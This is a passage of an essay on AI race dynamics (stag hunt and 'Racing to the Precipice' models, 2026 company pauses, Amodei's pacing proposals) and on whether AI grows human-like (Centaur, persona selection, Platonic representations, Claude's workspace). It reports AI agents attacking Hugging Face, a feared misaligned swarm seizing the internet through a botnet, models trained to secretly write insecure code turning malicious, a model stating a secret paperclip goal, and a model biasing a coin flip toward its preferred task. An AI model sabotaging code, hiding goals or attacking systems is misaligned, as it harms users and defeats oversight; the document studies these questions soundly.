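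A now does best by holding back if B holds back, but still loses less by racing if B races. So mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

When racing is less dangerous, A needs more trust in B to hold back. If the costs are 1.2 and 2.2 instead of 2 and 3, A has to be more than 83 per cent sure that B will hold back too. If a lone racer creates a cost below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Two developers who disagree about the danger may therefore be playing different games, and one that takes the danger seriously may still race because it knows that its rival doesn't take it seriously.

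Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in another way. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage if rivals can steal its models or catch up quickly. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only just true, because racing still gives the better payoff if the other player races, and it ties with restraint at 3 if the other player holds back. On these numbers, a player never does worse by racing. They need the danger a lone racer poses to itself to make restraint clearly better.

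Their better argument is that real players can influence each other. A country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too, and one that holds back can still bargain with its rival or try to deter it. Root (2026) also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared risks such as misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

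In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and choices also depended on what the opponent had just done. Participants had much less at stake than companies do, but the result suggests that a developer's caution depends on its position in the race as well as its beliefs about risk.

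### "Racing to the Precipice"

In practice, a developer can skip a few safety precautions or many. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which *n* teams each choose a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

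A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* · *e*, because it only matters who wins if the AI works. The gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. The cost is that, in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

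*s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
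| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely. Adding teams does too, except that it can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

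Surprisingly, the race is safest when no one knows any team's capabilities. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A larger lead lets the team be more careful and still win.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and no agreements, and nobody knows the real values of µ and *e*. But the model is still a reason to be cautious about the hopeful reading of the second game. Its teams cut corners even though a disaster would be equally bad for all of them, because taking each small risk slightly improves a team's chance of winning.

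The finding about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, while trust depends on knowledge of their precautions. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily count against letting outsiders inspect AI companies, but inspectors would learn about both, so it matters what they pass on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages secrecy. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Only a handful of companies now build frontier models, however.

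### Whether technology follows its own course

Some earlier thinkers argued that people would fail to stop a technology even without a race. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (1954), wrote about "technique", by which he meant all efficient methods, not only machines. He argued that once a more efficient method exists, people adopt it almost automatically, and that the problems it causes then call for more technique. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner, who did not think that machines have wills, described how people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have, so that a society can drift into major changes that nobody chose.

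The race models explain part of this, since competition puts anyone who refuses the more efficient method at a disadvantage. If competition is the cause, rivals who trust each other can stop. But if Ellul is right, an agreement to stop would not hold for long, because each party would still want the more efficient method for its own sake.

However, societies have restrained some technologies. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists nuclear technologies, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans, among others. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing AI, according to Scientific American. The main treaty is a good test because it bound two hostile powers that had already built the weapons.

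In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side inspected the other's bases and kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia denied the accusation.

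So rivals can give up a technology for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Ellul. But the treaty allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft, so neither side gave up the ability to strike at those distances. A similar treaty on AI would also be harder to check. Inspectors could count missiles, but an AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and better software lets a developer train an equally capable model on fewer chips.

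*AI as Normal Technology* also rejects the idea that technology determines its own future, and especially the idea that AI is an agent in that process. It predicts that AI will transform society over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control. This is a reasonable account of how technologies spread through an economy, but it is less reassuring about research inside a few companies, where a developer can put a new model to work the day it is finished.

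### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived in their race model for a leader whose rivals know how strong it is.

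Other events fit less well with the claim that competition makes it hard to slow down. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September it paused more of its training, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August.

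A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would have done none of this. But most of these pauses followed incidents, and a company has selfish reasons not to sell an agent that might attack strangers' computers. The pauses suggest that a developer suffers some of the harm from its own recklessness, as in the second game. They were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting the large training run. The argument about losing control is only that competition prevents anyone from slowing down for long enough, and a few weeks may not be enough.

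Employees also called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter is weaker evidence against the race models than the pauses are, because the players in both games already prefer mutual restraint to a race.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made more detailed proposals than the head of any other frontier developer. In September, he called on companies to slow how fast they improve their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but today's models are capable enough to do so. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent that time on alignment.

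He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face attack worried him. He feared, without offering a calculation, that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

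Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI development, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Das (2026) in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*.

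On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
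- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Regulators would block models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds.

The waiting period would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Safety research would be exempt. Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, where AI improves itself without people. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

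Anthropic's own version is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may extend the period.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better programs for detecting misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and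 alignment, with more than 100 to follow.

Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay. If so, it is better evidence against the race models than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic gave up time without a scandal forcing it to. A company near the front can still absorb such a delay, though Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay did no obvious harm with investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

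Amodei believes competition can also reward caution. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify the extra speed.

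OpenAI's promise about evaluators is an example of the race to the top, but there is less evidence that rivals are copying the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable account, says that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Anthropic's lobbying also counts against it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the proposals but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that passing the five principles will be one of his top priorities, so whether the company supports or opposes a strong bill will be a fairly clear test of that commitment.

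### Whether the waits are long enough

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks they are far too short. After the September essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have written 85 instead of 50. He thinks the driver has to stop the car.

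He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic could still stop its models for six more generations, and that each 14-day wait delays everything by the full 14 days. Together, the waits would delay development by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous. The second certainly is, because a company can keep training its next model and using older ones during the wait.

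On the same assumptions, legal waits of 60 to 90 days would add a total of 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. By his standard, the proposed law would create about the right amount of delay, and Anthropic's version would create a small fraction of that.

Waiting periods slow development more if the feedback loop speeds up. Ord showed that growth can only become infinite if generation times shrink towards zero. If every generation depends on the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. A short wait changes little while a new model takes months to train, but it would matter much more if training time fell to days. Even then, growth could still be very fast, and a developer might avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which clearly advances the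 frontier.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer waits unless its competitors do. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should delay it unconditionally. In the games above, unilateral restraint is the better choice only if the danger added by joining the race outweighs the gains. Häggström and Amodei disagree more about that danger than about the logic of racing. Häggström believes it does outweigh the gains, while Amodei believes careful developers can make the risk very small.

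Other critics doubt the approach itself. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so a regulator's approval could help companies justify continuing dangerously. This is a serious problem for capability thresholds. It matters less for a waiting period, which only requires the regulator to judge whether a model is more capable, not whether it is safe.

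### Whether slowing down helps rivals

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would go ahead. Das quotes Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, as making this objection and doubting that countries that distrust each other would all agree to stop. Amodei shares part of this worry and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

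He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay uses up roughly 12 to 23 per cent of the lead. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days, and Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. With 60-day waits, a 12-month lead would last six generations.

The real loss would probably be smaller, because work continues during a wait and followers learn from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that companies can catch up by training on a rival's outputs or by stealing its model, so a slower leader gives them less to copy. Amodei also wants to protect the lead in other ways, including by limiting China's access to advanced chips and American data centres. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says. But if Amodei's estimate is right, the United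 States could accept the waits for a while but not indefinitely.

Enforcement is a separate problem. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Das that people who think they can control the speed of AI are "just deluding themselves". Embedded evaluators are meant to address this by checking whether a company does what it promised. But thezvi reports that evaluators have not had the full access that employees have, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

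### Aguirre's hard limits

In March 2025 Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued that governments, not companies, should prevent anyone from building AI that is highly autonomous, broadly general and more intelligent than people. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties.

Aguirre proposes four measures. Governments would first require developers to measure and report the computing power they use. They would then cap the amount used for training a model and for running it, to keep models from becoming too powerful or too fast. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for any harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. The most capable systems would also need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development could go ahead. He considers the caps enforceable because only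 a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and they could build limits into the hardware.

Compute is easier to check than alignment, but a fixed cap on compute would weaken as software improved. If efficiency triples each year, after two years a capped developer could build what would once have taken nine times as much compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, against growing pressure from everyone who wanted to use AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect threats of sabotage against rival AI projects to delay progress rather than halt it.

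Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to limits on compute but prefers thresholds tied to safety, because they give companies a reason to make their technology safer. The choice depends largely on whether safety can be measured. If it can't, a cap on compute is crude but at least harder to satisfy with a misleading test result.

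Aguirre also disputes that anyone can win the race, because he thinks AGI would take power from whoever built it. If he is right, a lone racer would not get the payoff of 4 in the first game, and governments have a selfish reason to stop.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government has not adopted a speed limit. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

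Congress may become more willing to regulate AI. Democrats won a majority in November's midterm elections after a broad backlash against AI, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating it would be a top priority, according to Johnson. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further than Amodei, introducing a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. But Trump remains in office until January 2029 and could veto either kind of law. States have led on regulation so far, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes continuing disputes over whether federal law should override state laws.

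It is harder to tell how fast the Chinese government wants to go. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited research that found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was racing towards AGI. They warned that an American race could provoke China to race too.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The talks could help the two governments build the trust they need for mutual restraint. But the incident channel doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and neither government can use it to check how fast the other is training new models.

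## Reasons to expect AI to become more like human intelligence

Machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, which is why Pachocki thinks it is alien, but different processes can have similar results. Sharks and dolphins have much the same shape because both have to swim fast, although their ancestors were very different. AI could come to resemble people because developers train it on what people write and do, because it has to make sense of the same world, because it may arrive at some of the same solutions as the brain, and because companies want it to do human jobs. Some of these reasons make human-like errors likely, while others make human-like representations or motives likely.

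### Imitating human choices

A network that learns to predict human text also learns how people reason and where they go wrong. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt to build on this, a model called Centaur designed to predict what people do in psychology experiments.

Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a written record of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The record of a gambling experiment, for example, describes two slot machines, then lists which one the participant played each time and how many points they won. The training penalised the model only for failing to predict the choices. It left Llama's original parameters unchanged and adjusted only added ones, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the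 originals.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tried it on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101. They compared it with Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of experiment. The scores are averages of the −log *p* penalty used in pretraining, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
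|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from Psych-101 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, Centaur's penalty of 0.44 means that it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent. Llama gave it 56 per cent and the psychologists' models 57 per cent. Llama did nearly as well as models designed for these experiments, so ordinary text contains a lot of information about how people choose.

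Centaur can also simulate a human participant. In one gambling task it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did.

Critics doubt that Centaur gets these results the way people do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four when they removed the instructions, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time. When they left only the list of past choices, it beat those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand the instructions.

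The misleading instruction to choose J is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the record showed a participant who often chose something other than J, so a good forecaster would expect that person to keep ignoring the instruction. The result with only past choices is more troubling, because a model can do well on that test just by learning, for instance, how often people repeat a choice. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the critique does not refute the broader programme but does shift the burden of proof.

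In a later study, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the record. Masking what participants saw and the feedback they got made the models lose 76 per cent of what they had learned and do worse than chance. So these models do use the content of the experiments. But Oh and Gobet do not regard the models as theories of the mind, because they do not explain how a person arrives at a choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar objection to Centaur, pointing out that no serious theory of cognition would allow people to remember long lists better than short ones. A network trained like Centaur would presumably learn to predict this if the data showed it.

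An AI can also predict human errors without making them itself, just as an experienced teacher can predict pupils' mistakes. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, according to press coverage quoted by the blog ArnoldIT (2025).

AI may become better at imitating people as it advances, because larger models contain better models of people. Oh and Gobet tested this on unfamiliar experiments and found that, even before any training on human choices, a model ten times larger gave people's actual choices about 12 per cent more probability in one family of models and about 23 per cent more in another. They found that size hardly matters for new participants in familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion adjustable numbers can match Centaur, which has 70 billion. They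 also cite evidence that the later training that turns a model into an assistant makes it fit human behaviour less well.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that users interact with one particular character, even if the network can imitate many kinds of people. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate the people and fictional characters in its data, much as a novelist has to understand every character in a book. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. If they are right, AI assistants should resemble people in their motives as well as their choices.

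This would explain why models that researchers trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began to express a desire to harm people. Nothing in the code mentions harming anyone, but someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways.

For example, suppose the network initially assigns a 1 per cent chance that the Assistant is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious character would sabotage the code half the time, and a decent one 1 per cent of the time. After one example of sabotage, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to 34 per cent, and after two, to 96 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would provide it equally often and the chance would stay at 1 per cent. Indeed, when researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code, the models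 did not become broadly malicious.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. Researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists before the model is trained to play the Assistant, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Some of the Assistant's odder behaviour also suggests that it is modelled on humans. One Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

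According to Anthropic, where Marks and his co-authors work, human-like behaviour is the default, and the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. That is a strong claim, and the persona selection model itself allows several exceptions:

- The characters are not all human. When researchers started a sentence for Claude Opus 4 about its secret goal, it completed the sentence with making paperclips, the standard goal of a dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments.
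- The model predicts human-like intentions but not human-like abilities. A network can try to play a knowledgeable person and still claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, just as a novelist who is bad at chemistry will write a bad chemist.
- Enough reinforcement learning might create motives that belong to no character. Networks have learned superhuman chess with no human examples at all, so whatever drives their play did not come from imitating people.

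Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes. The model had to continue the message as the user, not as the Assistant. It made the coin land in favour of the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. Before its later training, the model showed no such bias across 50 versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences can therefore affect what the model writes even when it is not writing as the Assistant.

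Developers greatly expanded this later training during 2025. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their model did not become a worse guide, but they think it could become much less useful as training grows further.

### Convergence on one world

The argument from imitation applies only to AI that learns from people. A more general argument is that all systems that model the world well will end up representing it in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog are products of the same world, so a network that learns from enough photographs and another that learns from enough text might both come to represent that world.

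In their idealised mathematics, the similarity between two things depends on how much more often they occur together than they would by chance:

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*))]

If dogs and leads each appear in 1 per cent of scenes and appear together in 0.5 per cent, that is 50 times as often as chance would predict, which gives a similarity of about 3.9. This is a fact about the world, so in principle a network could learn it from either pictures or text.

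Testing the hypothesis requires comparing networks whose internal numbers have nothing obvious in common. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to one network and their captions to another, then checked whether the same picture-caption pairs ended up close together in both. For each pair, they found the *k* nearest neighbours in each network. The pair's score is the fraction of those *k* neighbours that appear in both lists, and the overall score is the average across all pairs.

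Here is an invented example with five items and *k* = 2:

| Item | Nearest in the picture network | Nearest in the text network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 0.5 |
| Car | lorry, dog | lorry, dog | 1 |
| Lorry | car, dog | car, cat | 0.5 |

The average is 0.7, but each item has only four possible neighbours, so two networks that had nothing in common would score 0.5 on average. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, as in the original study, the score expected by chance is about 0.01.

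Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with image models on this measure. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million items and found that the trend weakened as the number of items grew. One plausible reason is that in a small collection, a dog's nearest neighbours are the few other dogs, while in a collection with thousands of dogs, the networks also have to agree on which ten are most similar to it. The networks may share our broad categories but differ on the details.

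Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the scores that would arise by chance, and most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items were nearest neighbours, but not about how far away those neighbours were.

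*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this. It reports that networks do converge on which items are similar to which, both among neighbours and across the whole collection, and that more capable models generally converge more. But it finds much weaker convergence when the distances between items, which represent how similar they are, have to match closely. The tests therefore support a weaker claim than the original mathematics, in which distances should match too.

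Researchers also don't agree on what the networks are converging to, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the networks may partly be converging on what people find worth recording rather than on the world itself.

### Natural abstractions

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives a reason why different minds might arrive at the same concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and speed. Almost none of this detail affects anything outside the container. If we want to know whether the lid will blow off, the temperature, volume and amount of gas are enough. In symbols, *f*(*X*) is a good summary of a system *X* if it tells us as much about a distant thing *Y* as the whole system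 does:

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

Wentworth hypothesizes that most physical systems can be summarized with far less information than a full description would take, that a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. If he is right, an AI that had never read human text would still have something like our concept of a tree, because a tree's details have little effect on most of what happens around it.

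The evidence on nearest neighbours fits this fairly well, since two networks can share broad categories without matching on exact distances. But language models are a poor test of the hypothesis, because they could have learned our concepts directly from our writing. Wentworth's argument is also more convincing for trees and temperature than for politeness or fairness, which depend on how human societies work.

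Neither Wentworth's hypothesis nor the Platonic one predicts human-like motives, only human-like concepts.

### Brain recordings and similarity judgements

If networks converge because they model the same world, and the brain models it too, better networks should also resemble the brain more. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes this prediction as a test of the Platonic hypothesis.

Researchers usually compare language models with the brain by recording people's brain activity while they read or make choices, then giving a model the same material. They fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity. According to Oh and Gobet, Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that among models that have had only pretraining, larger ones resemble the brain more by this measure. Models trained further to follow instructions resembled it no more than pretrained models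 of the same size.

In *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in an experiment. The Centaur model's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. Learning to predict behaviour apparently made its representations more brain-like. In a second test, in which five people each read 1,000 short sentences, Centaur's advantage in correlation was only about 0.007 and barely statistically significant.

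These comparisons show that the network and the brain contain some of the same information, but not that they process it in the same way. Both might respond to how unusual a word is, for example, and have little else in common.

Psychologists can also compare people and networks without a scanner by asking which things are most alike. In one Psych-101 experiment, people see three words, such as tablet, fox and vent, and pick the odd one out. Such questions are closely related to the nearest-neighbour score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a proof that if two systems always agree on whether *B* or *C* is closer to *A*, they have the same nearest neighbours for every *k*, provided there are no ties.

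Training on Psych-101 improved Llama's predictions in every experiment, including this one. So Llama's original similarity judgments probably differed somewhat from people's, and a small adjustment brought the two closer. But some of the improvement may only come from Llama adapting to the format of the questions.

### A workspace inside Claude

The most striking resemblance between AI networks and the brain so far is in how they organise their thinking. According to global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, the brain consists of many specialised systems that mostly work separately and unconsciously. We become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a small workspace that makes it available to all of these systems.

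A network might develop something similar because a shared workspace requires fewer connections. If 100 parts each need to pass information to 100 others, connecting them directly takes 10,000 links. Connecting each part to a shared workspace instead takes only 200.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has such a structure, which they call the J-space. They looked for internal activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. To find it, they calculated how a tiny change in the activity *h* at one layer of the network would affect the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

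*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>layer</sub>

The averaging matters because it picks out thoughts that the model could put into words in many situations, not just in one.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the effect of changing these thoughts. When they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared inside the network, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. They replaced it with the pattern for "ant", and Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all at once, so several processes were reading from the same place.

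The rest of the network resembles the brain's unconscious processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. When researchers removed the J-space's contents, Claude could still write fluently and find facts in a passage, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French, but continued it in perfect Spanish.

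Nobody designed this structure, which makes it good evidence that training can arrive at the same solution as evolution. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the human brain, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They are not neutral, since it supports their theory, but they also describe several differences:

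- Information enters the human workspace suddenly and all at once, a process they call ignition. Later analyses found signs of this in Claude, but Dehaene and Naccache do not consider it fully demonstrated.
- The J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Many of the 25 overlap, however, and the number of separate ideas may be closer to six.
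- Signals in the brain keep circulating, even when a person is resting. In Claude they pass through the network in one direction, although each word it writes feeds into the next pass.
- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own experiences.

The method also looks only for thoughts that match single words, so it may make Claude's thinking seem more verbal than it is. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, which suggests the structure is not unique to Claude. Both *J-Space* and Anthropic say the finding doesn't settle whether models have experiences. The finding also doesn't show that Claude has human-like motives, because a workspace can hold any goal.

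### What developers and buyers want

People also make AI more human-like on purpose. Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and empathetic, and according to a lecture by Lambert, it began training for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness with Claude 3. This training affects the character that users meet, so it could make an AI's motives, as well as its manners, more human-like.

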